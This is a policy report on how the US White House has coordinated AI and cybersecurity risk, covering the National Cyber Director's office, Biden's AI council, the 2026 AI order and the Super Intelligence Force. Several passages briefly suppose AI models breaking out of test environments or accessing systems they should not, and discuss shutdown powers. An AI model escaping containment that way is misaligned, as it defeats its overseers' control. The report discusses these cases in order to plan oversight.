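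How the government settles one dispute will affect how much the next developer shares. An anonymous lawyer in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* asked why any company would cooperate with tests if the government might act on results the company thinks are wrong. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests instead that fear of scrutiny may make the voluntary framework close to mandatory. Both could be right, because developers might all take part while showing the government as little as they can.

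### Where only Congress can help

The president can give a coordinator most of the powers that apply within the government. Powers over private companies generally require a statute, and existing statutes provide only some of the powers a coordinator would want.

| Problem | What the president can order now | What would need new law |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at AI labs | Agencies share the reports they receive | A general duty to monitor, keep logs and report, with protection for candid reports |
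| Test results | Agencies show the coordinator what their agreements allow | A right to test a model when its developer refuses |
| Disputed danger | Agencies state their positions before acting | A clear power to delay a release, including to Americans |
| Loss of control | Agencies take assigned roles and disconnect the model from federal systems | A clear power to make a developer shut a model down |

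Some existing laws can be applied to AI, even if they were not designed for it. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. A president could try this again if Congress keeps renewing the act, though developers might challenge it in court. Export law is less suitable. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department normally uses its private letters to stop exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and the breadth of the Anthropic order is unprecedented. Just Security predicts that the department will keep issuing such one-off directives unless the government considers broader safety rules. The Super Intelligence Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting in October, according to *Super Intelligence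 Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

If Congress creates powers such as ordering a company to shut down a model, it should probably give them to an agency and require that agency to consult the coordinator before using them. A coordinator who held such powers would be a regulator and, with a staff of three lawyers, would spend much of the year defending those orders in court.

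## The record of the National Cyber Director since 2021

The National Cyber Director is the coordinator in American government most like the one that people propose for AI risk. The position is created by statute and requires Senate confirmation, and the director has a separate staff and a small say over budgets. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) has also dealt with AI risk itself. Nearly all of the office's record comes from the tenures of Chris Inglis, Kemba Walden (acting director), Harry Coker and Sean Cairncross. All four worked under section 1752, so differences in the law can't explain why some of them got more done than others.

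### A strategy and a list of tasks

Inglis took over an office with almost no staff or money in July 2021. He spent much of the next 19 months hiring people and drafting a national cybersecurity strategy, which President Biden released in March 2023. Inglis had left two weeks earlier, so his deputy, Walden, launched it.

The strategy's main idea was to shift more of the burden of security from small businesses and individuals to big technology companies. ONCD wanted Congress to make software companies liable for carelessly made products, which the Solarium Commission had proposed while Inglis was a member. On the influence test, the proposal counts as putting an item on the agenda, but Congress passed no such law under Biden. ONCD also favored mandatory security rules where voluntary ones had failed. Inglis deserves less credit for that, because Homeland Security had begun imposing rules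 on pipeline companies in May 2021, after the Colonial attack and before he took office.

In July 2023 Walden's office published its plan for carrying out the strategy. The plan gave each of its 69 tasks a lead agency and a due date, so the public could see if an agency was late. The same month, the office released a plan for training more cybersecurity workers and started asking companies which cyber regulations conflicted. By then Biden had reportedly decided to give the permanent job to someone else.

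The office's most productive months came under a director whom the Senate had never confirmed and the president didn't intend to keep, although much of the drafting was done under Inglis. Still, for this kind of work, whether the president has approved the text seems to matter more than whether the Senate has confirmed the director.

In February 2024, however, GAO auditors found that the strategy and plan didn't include full cost estimates or measures of whether the tasks made anyone safer. ONCD's staff answered that good measures of that kind didn't yet exist in cybersecurity. They had a point, but without such measures an agency could finish some tasks just by publishing a report or holding a workshop.

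### What a completion rate can show

In May 2024, five months into Coker's term, ONCD reported that agencies had finished 33 of the 36 tasks due by then. It also published a longer list of 100 tasks.

That result looks less impressive when compared with agencies' progress on a list that ONCD didn't write. In May 2021, two months before Inglis started, Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity that the National Security Council (NSC) staff had coordinated. GAO later found that agencies had fully completed 49 of the order's 55 requirements and partly completed five. The remaining requirement didn't apply, so agencies had fully completed 91 percent of those that did.

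The comparison is rough because GAO counted nearly three years after the order, when agencies had had plenty of time to catch up, while ONCD graded its own plan soon after the due dates. ONCD may also have helped with the order once it had staff. But the two results are close enough to suggest that both owe much to a public list of named agencies and dates, whoever keeps it.

Internet routing is a better candidate for a problem that needed the office. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and mostly accept these announcements without checking them, so an attacker can announce a false route and divert someone else's traffic. A network can protect its addresses by registering them cryptographically. Federal agencies had been slow to do this, partly because each first had to sign an agreement with the registry that manages North American addresses. No department had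 much reason to handle this legal work for the others. ONCD did so, and in September 2024 it expected such agreements to cover more than 60 percent of the government's advertised address space by the end of the year.

| Change | Would it have happened without ONCD? |
|---|---|
| A national strategy | Probably, since the White House published strategies in 2003 and 2018 without the office, though perhaps not one proposing software liability |
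| Most of the 2021 order's requirements | Yes; the order came before the first director |
| A public task list with dates | Perhaps not, because the NSC staff seldom publish their plans |
| Safer routing for federal networks | Probably, but years later |
| The June 2026 AI order | Yes, since the Treasury Secretary was pushing for it |

These are judgments, and someone who worked in the office might reasonably give more weight to conversations that left no public trace. There is no public record of a National Cyber Director winning an open dispute with a cabinet secretary, as Barry McCaffrey did over the Pentagon's drug budget. There is also little evidence that the annual budget memos ONCD wrote with OMB moved money.

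### Two cyber chiefs in one White House

Under Biden, ONCD shared responsibility for cybersecurity with Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, who started about six months before Inglis and stayed until the end of the administration. She led the response to major attacks, organized an international coalition against ransomware, and worked on new security rules for particular industries. ONCD was responsible for the strategy and its task list, the budget memos, the cyber workforce, and aligning regulations.

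Inglis explained the split by saying that ONCD worked on making cyberspace itself more secure, while Neuberger's staff used diplomacy, sanctions and other pressure from outside it. But some problems, such as a ransomware attack on a pipeline, call for both. In practice, the work was divided more by urgency. Neuberger, who could use the NSC's committees and reach the national security adviser quickly, handled the urgent work, leaving the slower work to ONCD.

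Biden had originally given Neuberger's post the lead on cyber strategy, but ONCD drafted the 2023 strategy. If the two offices fought over this, ONCD won, and it may be the office's clearest victory inside the White House. But ONCD did not consistently take the lead after that. When Biden signed a second large cybersecurity order in January 2025, days before leaving office, Neuberger presented it to reporters.

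The split between ONCD and the NSC staff was reasonable. Michael Daniel had warned that the NSC staff were badly placed to work with companies, and ONCD could do that work without stopping for every hacking incident. But presidents pay attention to emergencies, so whoever handles them gets the president's time. A president who appoints an AI coordinator but leaves an NSC deputy in charge of dangerous models should expect the coordinator to end up with the workforce training programs.

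### Why conflicting regulations stayed that way

Aligning the government's cyber regulations is close to a pure coordination problem, and all four directors made little headway with it.

A company that provides an essential service often answers to several regulators. In 2024, for example, a publicly traded bank had 36 hours to report a serious cyber incident to its banking regulator, and four business days to tell investors once it judged the incident material. The regulator and investors should both know, but the staff writing the reports may also be the ones trying to restore payments.

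In July 2026 GAO counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations and found that 80 had the same kind of reporting requirement as another one, according to MLex's *US GAO says multiple sectors subject to potentially duplicative cybersecurity rules* (2026). That is an upper limit on the duplication, since two rules can both require reports without covering the same company. GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), published in March, reports that some industry representatives on a GAO panel complained of redundant work. According to MeriTalk, panelists said the costs took money and skilled people away from securing systems, especially at smaller firms. The complaint is at least partly about paperwork that does not improve security, although companies would like fewer rules anyway.

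ONCD began its effort to harmonize regulations sensibly, by asking companies for examples. It received 86 responses in 2023, covering 11 of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and planned a pilot project in which regulators would accept each other's findings. The title of GAO's June 2024 testimony to the Senate fairly sums up the agency's view of the effort: *Efforts Initiated to Harmonize Regulations, but Significant Work Remains* (Hinchman, 2024).

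The main obstacle seemed to be independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which the White House had traditionally not controlled. In GovCIO Media's *Feds Call for Harmonization of Cybersecurity Regulations*, Hinchman urged Congress to bring them into the process. A senator was already drafting a bill to create a committee at ONCD that every regulator would have to join, and argued at a U.S. Senate hearing that only Congress could make them join. Congress didn't pass the bill that session.

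A memorandum of April 2024 gave ONCD and Homeland Security the job of aligning regulators' rules. A forum where regulators compared their rules has been dormant since late 2024, Cybersecurity Dive reports. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of existing infrastructure policy, and agencies paused some of the alignment work pending that review. Officials were still reviewing the memorandum in June 2026, according to CyberScoop.

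The forum went quiet before Trump took office, so his review can't be the whole explanation. The regulations still conflict even though the White House can now review the independent regulators' rules and fire most of their members, so the regulators' independence can't be the whole explanation either. No one seems to have both the time and the standing to do tedious work that no president will campaign on. For a second GAO report, also called *Cybersecurity Regulations*, auditors interviewed officials at Homeland Security and the Federal Communications Commission. They "sought information" from ONCD in September 2025 and again in June 2026, which suggests they may not have received much.

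An AI coordinator would find this job easier at the start, because few federal agencies have yet written rules on reporting AI incidents, and agreeing on a single form is simpler than merging several existing ones.

### Cairncross's fifteen months

Cairncross took office in August 2025. His office oversaw a new seven-page national cyber strategy, which the White House released in March 2026 (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). The strategy put more weight on offensive operations than Biden's had.

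The 2026 strategy's short length mattered less than the lack of a published plan for carrying it out. Walden's office had turned the 2023 strategy into a list of tasks in about four months. Four months after the 2026 strategy, the administration had still not published such a plan, so no one could calculate a completion rate.

Cairncross did start some small, practical projects. *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (Otto, 2026) describes a program that offered cybersecurity help to water utilities in Texas and a six-month pilot for rural hospitals in South Carolina. Such organizations rarely have money for security, so these projects may have done more good per dollar than a strategy document. But each covered a single state, and CISA might have run them itself if it had not lost a third of its staff.

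The evidence on AI is mixed. Otto credits Cairncross with helping to shape the June 2026 order and reports that he was to co-lead a group tracking a nonbinding security pledge by AI companies. After Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, Cairncross held technical meetings with the company's leaders. Frazier reported in early June that several sources expected Cairncross to lead the administration's next steps on AI, but the order published that week did not put him in charge of anything.

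Cairncross's views make his record harder to judge. According to CyberScoop, he warned in October that once government gets directly involved in AI, it tends to want to "adjust the dials", and that this would slow innovation. If he wanted the government to do less, he didn't fail merely because it did little. He presumably liked that the final order was voluntary and fairly mild, but David Sacks was mostly responsible for weakening it.

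Meanwhile, the office was losing staff. Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, left in June and later joined OpenAI, and other senior staff left after the AI order came out. By November ONCD had no more than 25 people, according to a senior official quoted by Politico and cited in Raw Story's *Stephen Miller 'cleaning house' while Trump shames his latest casualty* (2026). The official was attacking Cairncross, so the number may be too low.

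### The removal of November 2026

Several major American computer systems failed during Cairncross's last week in office. On November 12 a Microsoft outage took down Outlook and Teams. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration halted flights nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency had problems over the next few days. Officials said they had no evidence of a coordinated attack. Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, so from January the White House would need Democratic votes to confirm any nominee.

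*Trump's cyber chief is leaving before Democrats take over the Senate* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) reported on November 19 that Cairncross was leaving. Two sources said that his exit was amicable, that he didn't want to serve another two years, and that he was leaving in time for a Republican Senate to confirm his successor.

A different account appeared the same evening. Two White House officials told Axios that Stephen Miller, Trump's new chief of staff, had pushed Cairncross out because he "lacked the strong cyber credentials to perform the job". *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (Hanson, 2026) reports both accounts. The Jerusalem Post's *White House cyber director Sean Cairncross 'fired' by Donald Trump* reports that a person close to the White House told Reuters he had been "fired" with the president's full support. Cairncross declined to comment.

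*Trump didn't think fired US cyber director Sean Cairncross was 'good enough'* (Combs, 2026) reports the explanation Trump gave the next day. That explanation is hard to reconcile with an amicable resignation, though Cairncross may have been planning to leave anyway.

Why Trump fired him is less clear. The complaint about credentials was accurate, but Cairncross had told the Senate about his lack of technical background before it confirmed him in August 2025, and Inglis, who had spent much of his career at the National Security Agency, had endorsed him anyway. By November 2026, however, Miller had replaced Susie Wiles as chief of staff. An industry source told Politico that Miller was "cleaning house" of people loyal to Wiles, and a White House official said Miller began looking for a new cyber director in his first week.

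The outages probably made the decision easier to defend, but they may not have prompted it if Miller began his search in his first week, as reported. The people who stressed credentials worked in a White House that Miller now ran, and would naturally prefer that explanation to a purge. Still, the replacement had a much stronger background in the field, which a purely factional choice wouldn't have required.

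That replacement was Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, who had held senior technology jobs at companies including Siemens and Unilever. Trump named her acting director on November 19 and four days later decided to nominate her for the permanent job. She then had to give up the acting job, because an official can't be both the nominee and the acting head (Starks, 2026, *Kirsten Davies to become national cyber director nominee*). She stayed on as a senior adviser, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, became acting cyber director while she awaited Senate confirmation (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*).

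Clayton brings ONCD more access to the president than it has probably ever had, but he already had two large jobs. The arrangement also creates a conflict, because Section 1752 bars the cyber director from directing intelligence work, and Clayton directs it from his other office. A company that finds a flaw in its software wants the flaw fixed, while an intelligence agency may want to exploit it first. Some companies may therefore be more careful about what they tell an acting cyber director who also oversees intelligence work.

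### Too weak, or not trusted enough?

Critics of the office's design say it lacks authority. Frazier argues that ONCD can't oversee cyber spending across the government and depends too much on personalities. The successor to the Solarium Commission agrees. It assesses each year how much of the commission's advice the government has followed, and in the 2025 assessment, Ma and Montgomery put the share of recommendations fully carried out at about 35 percent, down from about 48 percent a year earlier. Much of the decline came from cuts at CISA and other agencies, which ONCD had no power to stop. The group is not neutral, since it is defending the commission's original plan for a stronger director, but the cuts can be verified independently.

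Others would say the office worked well enough when the White House trusted its director. They can point to the 2023 strategy, which Biden signed, and to the sudden end of Cairncross's tenure once his patron was gone. But people tend to infer trust from results, which weakens this view. Walden's record also counts against it, since Biden trusted her enough to run the office but not enough to give her the job, and she got more done than Cairncross did in nearly twice the time.

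Each view explains a different part of the record. ONCD did not clearly shift departments' spending, align regulations or take charge of a major incident under any of its four directors. The directors had very different careers and served two very different presidents, so the most likely cause is the law they all worked under, which let them advise and review but not decide. However, the law was the same when the office produced 69 tasks in four months and when it produced none. That difference must come from trust, staff and the director's willingness to act, and the evidence can't easily separate these.

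Stronger legal powers would not have helped every director. If Congress had let Cairncross certify budgets, he would have had no published plan to certify them against. The drug office had the same problem in 2017.

### What the office's survival proves

ONCD has lasted through a change of president and party, which counts in its favor under the influence test. The best evidence that the statute helped is a comparison between 2018 and 2026, when a White House cyber chief lost his job soon after his patron left. In 2018 John Bolton abolished the post within days, and nobody held it again. In 2026 Trump named a replacement the same day and a nominee within the week. The law may not be the only reason, since the outages would have made it embarrassing to leave the job empty, but the White House could no longer abolish the post as it had in 2018.

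ONCD's survival is much weaker evidence of its influence. The pandemic office still exists but is nearly empty, and ONCD had lost much of its own staff by the time Cairncross left. ONCD also has not yet faced a president who openly wanted to close it. Trump let it shrink but did not ask Congress to change the law.

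## Who has coordinated AI risk in the White House since 2023

Since October 2023, the lead on AI risk has passed from a council of senior officials to a venture capitalist, then informally to the chief of staff, and then to a task force under the Director of National Intelligence. Congress created none of these arrangements, and each of the first three ended when one person left the White House. The National Cyber Director has never had the lead on AI risk.

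### Biden's AI council

President Biden created the White House AI Council on October 30, 2023, through *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023). Its chair, Bruce Reed, was a deputy chief of staff with the rank to press cabinet secretaries. The council had more than two dozen other members, including most of the cabinet and the National Cyber Director. Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cybersecurity and AI who already worked in the White House, was special adviser on AI and knew enough about the technology to judge the secretaries' answers.

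The council's main tool was the order, which gave agencies a long list of tasks, most of them due within a year. In October 2024 the White House announced that agencies had finished more than 100 of them on schedule. That was the White House's own assessment, and many of the tasks required only a report or guidance. But Commerce also set up an AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, which by August 2024 had agreements to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Agencies had also finished nearly all the tasks in Biden's 2021 cybersecurity order, which had no such council, so the deadlines probably helped.

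In October 2024 Biden added a national security memorandum on AI. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists safety, security and hiring among the memorandum's priorities. The memorandum helped coordination most by dividing up testing. The institute became developers' main contact in government, the National Security Agency (NSA) took on classified testing of models' hacking abilities, and the Energy Department took on testing for nuclear risks. The documents President Trump signed in June 2026 are less clear about who tests what.

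Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day in office, which also ended the council. The earlier memorandum remained in effect for more than 16 months after that, until Trump's June 2026 memorandum on military and intelligence AI rescinded it, according to Particle.news' *Trump Orders Rapid AI Integration Across U.S. Military and Intelligence*.

### Sacks and the rules he opposed

Three days after taking office, Trump ordered a new AI plan from his science adviser, his national security adviser and David Sacks, who held the new post of special adviser for AI and crypto. Dean Ball wrote most of the plan. Sacks worked part-time, with no budget and few staff, but the president listened to him.

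Sacks's clearest effects on policy came from removing or blocking rules. He publicly opposed a Biden rule that would have limited exports of AI chips to most of the world, and the Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. He also wanted a single national AI policy to replace state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking Sacks and the science adviser to propose a national law.

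Sacks changed the administration's AI agenda and probably some of its decisions. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* describes him and his colleague Sriram Krishnan as key architects of that agenda. However, Trump had promised to deregulate AI before hiring Sacks and might have pursued most of it without him.

AI risk was only a small part of what Sacks coordinated. He thought warnings of AI catastrophe were overblown, and his main aim was to help American companies stay ahead of China's. The 2025 action plan recommended that CAISI test the most capable models for national security risks, but it didn't settle what the government would do if a model turned out to be dangerous. After Sacks left, the release of Mythos forced the White House to work that out quickly.

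Krishnan soon followed him. He would leave at the end of June to start an outside institution for AI policy, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026). Axios reported that his departure left Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council to carry on the two men's work inside the White House.

### The chief of staff takes over

Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, was the closest thing to an AI coordinator from about the time Sacks left until November 2026. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls her the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" and describes her coordinating the departments that worked on AI.

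In June, however, Axios reported that Wiles was not usually involved in day-to-day AI policy. Both accounts could be right if she decided whose concerns reached the president and left the details to others. Her role may also have grown over the summer.

One example supports the first explanation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial system. Wiles was receptive and helped reopen communication with Anthropic while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was openly hostile to the company. Few other officials could have overcome a defense secretary's objections, and Wiles did so without needing authority from a statute.

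But she doesn't seem to have settled who was in charge of what. After Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June, Chris Fall, the head of CAISI, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, both held technical meetings in Washington. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was at the G7 summit discussing wider access to advanced models. Amazon had taken its concerns about Anthropic's models to Bessent, whose department doesn't oversee model testing.

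Axios's unnamed sources said a quarrel between Bessent and Cairncross was getting worse. Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, and Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross wasn't acting urgently enough. The White House spokeswoman replied that the two were working closely together. The duplicated meetings are better evidence than either statement, since they suggest that nobody had told either office to leave the work to the other.

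*Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that by October Wiles and Bessent had worked behind the scenes for some oversight of AI, including voluntary reviews of new models, which Commerce managed. Curi's unnamed sources said these reviews had covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Wiles probably deserves some credit for the reviews, but the companies had also seen what Commerce did to Anthropic and may have wanted to avoid the same treatment.

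### The order Trump pulled in May

The order Trump signed on June 2, 2026 shows how little protection an informal coordinator gives the departments. Bessent had pushed for the order, but Trump postponed it in May without warning him or Cairncross, reportedly after Sacks, who had already left the White House, called to object to its 90-day review window. The signed order allows 30 days for review.

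The 30 days in this sequence are certain because they are in the published order, but the phone call and the surprise to Bessent and Cairncross come from press accounts of private conversations. Bessent's complaint that Cairncross was too slow comes from a Politico report that others have repeated. Axios's unnamed sources describe the same quarrel, but they could be the same people who spoke to Politico. Bessent's allies also had a reason to say that Sacks had gone behind his back.

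Sacks's argument was reasonable, because developers release new models every few months and a 90-day review could take up much of the time before the next one. Banks and hospitals would also have had to wait longer for a tool that finds flaws in their software. Bessent could have answered that the NSA needs time to test a model properly, but if the reports are accurate, he didn't get the chance before Trump decided.

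Wiles, the chief of staff, was supposedly managing AI policy at the time. Either she knew about the objection and did not tell Bessent, or Sacks bypassed her too. In both cases Bessent, a cabinet secretary who had her support, lost to Sacks, a former adviser who intervened by phone.

The signed order kept the NSA's benchmark and voluntary early access to new models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing or "pre-clearance", and contrasts it with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach".

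Sacks's victory lasted ten days, until June 12, when Lutnick sent Anthropic his letter restricting its models. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could spread to other companies. The promise not to license models didn't prevent this because it limited only what the June order authorized, and Lutnick was using export law. Sacks had persuaded the president to soften the order, but nobody made sure that other departments followed the softer policy. A coordinator who wanted light regulation would have needed control over Commerce's letter as well as the order.

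### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's plans for a new AI czar seemed to have stalled by late September. Gold wrote on September 29 that it was unclear whether a czar or a task force was still a priority (*Trump plans for AI czar languish ahead of CEO meeting*, 2026). Later that day, Trump met technology executives, who signed a voluntary accord promising outside audits and controls to keep models from accessing systems they shouldn't. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

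Five days later he announced a task force on social media instead. He called it the Super Intelligence Force because he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and has told agencies to use his preferred term. The task force has a chair and three vice chairs, all with other full-time jobs. Reuters' *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026) describes how they divided the work at their first official meeting on October 15.

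| Official | Regular job | Work on the task force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton, chair | Director of National Intelligence | Leads the group on carrying out the accord, originally with Cairncross |
| Emil Michael, vice chair | Pentagon technology chief | Reporting and response, including a way for AI labs to warn the government early about breaches and hacks |
| Scott Kupor, vice chair | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Critical infrastructure |
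| Andrew Ferguson, vice chair | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Law enforcement and responsibility |

*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks among the other members. Commerce has none of the four leadership posts, although it tests models and can restrict exports. Kupor's assignment is also odd, because his agency handles federal hiring, while CISA protects infrastructure. He told Curi he would start by consulting the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries.

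The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to a Fortune article from when Wiles still had that job. It adopted its charter at the October meeting, which began a 120-day term that ends on February 12, 2027. Before then, it must give Trump a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibilities. Press accounts of the charter rely on a White House announcement and readout and don't quote its text, so its exact terms are hard to establish.

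The task force has also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study AI risk. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, lists the study's three subjects as cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last two are welcome, since the June order's benchmark covered only hacking. But Sacks leads the study, and the council's members from Nvidia and Meta, which both signed the accord, will help assess risks from their own industry.

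When Trump announced the force, he didn't say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It has no basis in statute, and press reports mention no separate budget or staff. In October its leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan, but Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would handle any enforcement.

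The threat is credible because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise can count as deception. Ferguson could therefore investigate a company that signed the accord and ignored it, though he would have to show that the promise mattered to its customers. Like the committee on classified computer systems, the force can draw on its members' legal powers.

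### Scoring the four arrangements

The ratings below are judgments, and they apply only to AI risk. Sacks would score higher as a coordinator of AI policy in general.

| | Access | Law | Money | Staff | Working powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's council, 2023–2025 | Good, through a deputy chief of staff | Executive order | None of its own | A few experts, plus agency staff | Strong inside government: assigned tasks with deadlines |
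| Sacks, 2025–March 2026 | Very good, but personal | Executive order | None | Very few, and he was part-time | Moderate: helped write plans and orders |
| Wiles, March–November 2026 | Best of the four | None | None | No known AI staff | Moderate: could press any secretary, but had no written mandate |
| Super Intelligence Force, since October 2026 | Good on paper | Charter, no statute | None reported | None reported | Moderate: members can use their agencies' powers |

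All four had good access to the president, and none had a statute or a budget, so we can't tell from these cases what either would add. Differences in access also explain little of the difference in results. Reed's council under Biden got the most work out of agencies, although Wiles outranked Reed. The obvious difference is that Biden had given agencies a public list of AI tasks covering nearly the whole government.

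But Biden also wanted more rules for AI, and Trump wanted fewer. Good coordination helps reduce AI risk only if the president wants to reduce it. If Trump had kept Biden's council and told it to remove obstacles to AI companies, it might have met just as many deadlines and done much less about risk.

### Filling the gap in November

LAist's *Trump replaces Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller as chief of staff* (2026) reports that Trump made the change on November 6, a few days after Republicans lost control of Congress. Cairncross was out thirteen days later. About five weeks after starting work, the Super Intelligence Force had lost the chief of staff it reported to and one of the two leaders of its group on the accord.

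The reporting line probably passed to Miller automatically, since he holds the same office. But nobody had written down Wiles's informal role, and much of it depended on her relationships with Bessent, the other secretaries and Anthropic. Miller can call the same people, but he may not want to. There is little public evidence of his views on AI risk.

The White House filled the cyber vacancy faster, with Kirsten Davies as the nominee and Clayton as acting director until the Senate confirms her. A White House official told Matishak (2026, *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar*) that Trump chose Davies because of her support from industry and government leaders. As acting director, Clayton now holds both posts whose occupants were supposed to lead the accord group together.

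The force kept working despite the changes. On December 3 Clayton, all three vice chairs and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, met the six companies that had signed the accord: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord had listed commitments without dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the schedule that came out of the meeting. By December 31 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.

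A fifth commitment is weaker. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet its own deadline by hiring an auditor on December 31, before anyone has examined a model.

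Still, the force got the companies to set dates for the audits during a staff upheaval, which suggests it depends less on any one person than Wiles's arrangement did. The companies had already promised the audits, so they might have set dates anyway. But on the influence test, the dates are the best evidence so far that the force has changed anything.

### An intelligence chief as AI coordinator

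Clayton's position lets him compare NSA's classified test results with intelligence on foreign AI, which few other officials could do. It also helps him assess the recent discoveries about encryption. At the December meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post. Checking that claim requires knowing which secret systems use the affected methods and which foreign governments might exploit them. Many of the people with that knowledge work for agencies that Clayton oversees.

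Clayton also has the standing to argue with cabinet secretaries, and because the Senate confirmed him, the president could delegate legal powers to him. His regular job is good preparation too. Curi reports that he is expected to bring cohesion to the group, much as he does with the intelligence agencies. But when Trump gave him the task force, he had held the intelligence job only since the summer.

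Clayton's limited time is the most obvious problem. Even if the intelligence agencies took up only half of a five-day week, AI and cybersecurity would get a little over a day each, and a crisis abroad would probably take up that time too. Confirming Davies would help, but Clayton would still have two jobs, and the three vice chairs each have an agency or a large office to run.

Secrecy is harder to fix. Suppose a lab's model breaks out of a test and the lab sends its logs to a task force led by intelligence and defense officials. Rules restrict what intelligence agencies can collect about Americans. The lab can agree to share its own records, but the logs may include the conversations of customers who haven't consented. A civilian agency could receive the logs first and remove what the intelligence agencies don't need, though this would cause some delay.

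An intelligence office also tends to classify what it discusses. Many officials at civilian regulators have no clearance, so they could miss a meeting about a danger they would have to manage. A health official planning for AI-designed pathogens needs to know what a model can do, even if the details of the test are secret. Ferguson's seat links the force to one civilian regulator. Clayton also knows civilian regulation, because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term.

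Clayton seems well suited to the parts of the job that involve hacking, foreign theft of models and secret evidence, but less suited to biosecurity, consumer protection or disputes that the public needs to understand. A full-time deputy from a civilian agency could cover much of the second group. The present vice chairs can't easily do so because, like Clayton, they serve part-time.

### The argument over a light arrangement

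Making the administration's case, Kupor told Curi that the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and write rules that soon become obsolete and have unintended effects. He suggested that the force might divide AI regulation among existing agencies. He and other officials think outside audits and reports to company boards can be about as effective as government oversight. Under securities law, directors who receive a written warning about a dangerous model and hide it from investors could face serious penalties.

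The speed of the past few months supports Kupor's view. The force had a charter 11 days after Trump announced it, while the first National Cyber Director took office about six months after the law that created the job. The voluntary reviews covered three leading developers without a new statute. If Congress had legislated in 2024, it might well have written rules for chatbots that didn't cover agents that break out of their test environments.

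But Kupor argues mainly against fixed rules for companies. That gives little reason to oppose a permanent coordinator with staff and money, since a law could create the office and leave the technical thresholds for later. Securities law protects investors, so it works best when harm to the public would also lower the share price. A model that helps someone make a pathogen might do enormous damage before it affects any company's accounts.

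Critics of the arrangement can point out that much of it is optional. Trump calls the accord "morally binding", which means that no court will enforce it directly. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six signatories. The format isn't new, either. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised Biden that they would let independent experts help test their models before release. Trump's request for outside auditors three years later suggests that those promises were not enough.

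The officials in charge also disagree about the goal. Curi describes Sacks and Michael as wary of anything that might slow development, while Bessent has favored some oversight. Having both sides on one task force is better than having them call the president separately, and it could produce a lasting policy. But the task force could also write a report vague enough for everyone to sign, particularly now that Wiles, who leaned toward oversight, is gone.

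The force's schedule makes it hard to know soon whether the light approach has worked. The companies' last deadlines fall on January 31, and the force's 120 days end on February 12. Unless Trump extends the charter, the force's leaders will have 12 days to find out whether the companies did what they promised, and probably no audit will be finished by then.

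## Proposed AI risk coordinators compared and tested

By the time the Super Intelligence Force's charter expires, Democrats will control both houses of Congress, and both Congress and the White House will have a reason to ask what should replace the Force. Most of the available plans would create a regulator or a testing agency, and few would create a coordinator.

The difference matters because a regulator has power over companies, not over other departments. If Congress lets the Commerce Secretary stop the release of a dangerous model, that alone won't make the Secretary listen to Treasury officials who want banks to have it immediately.

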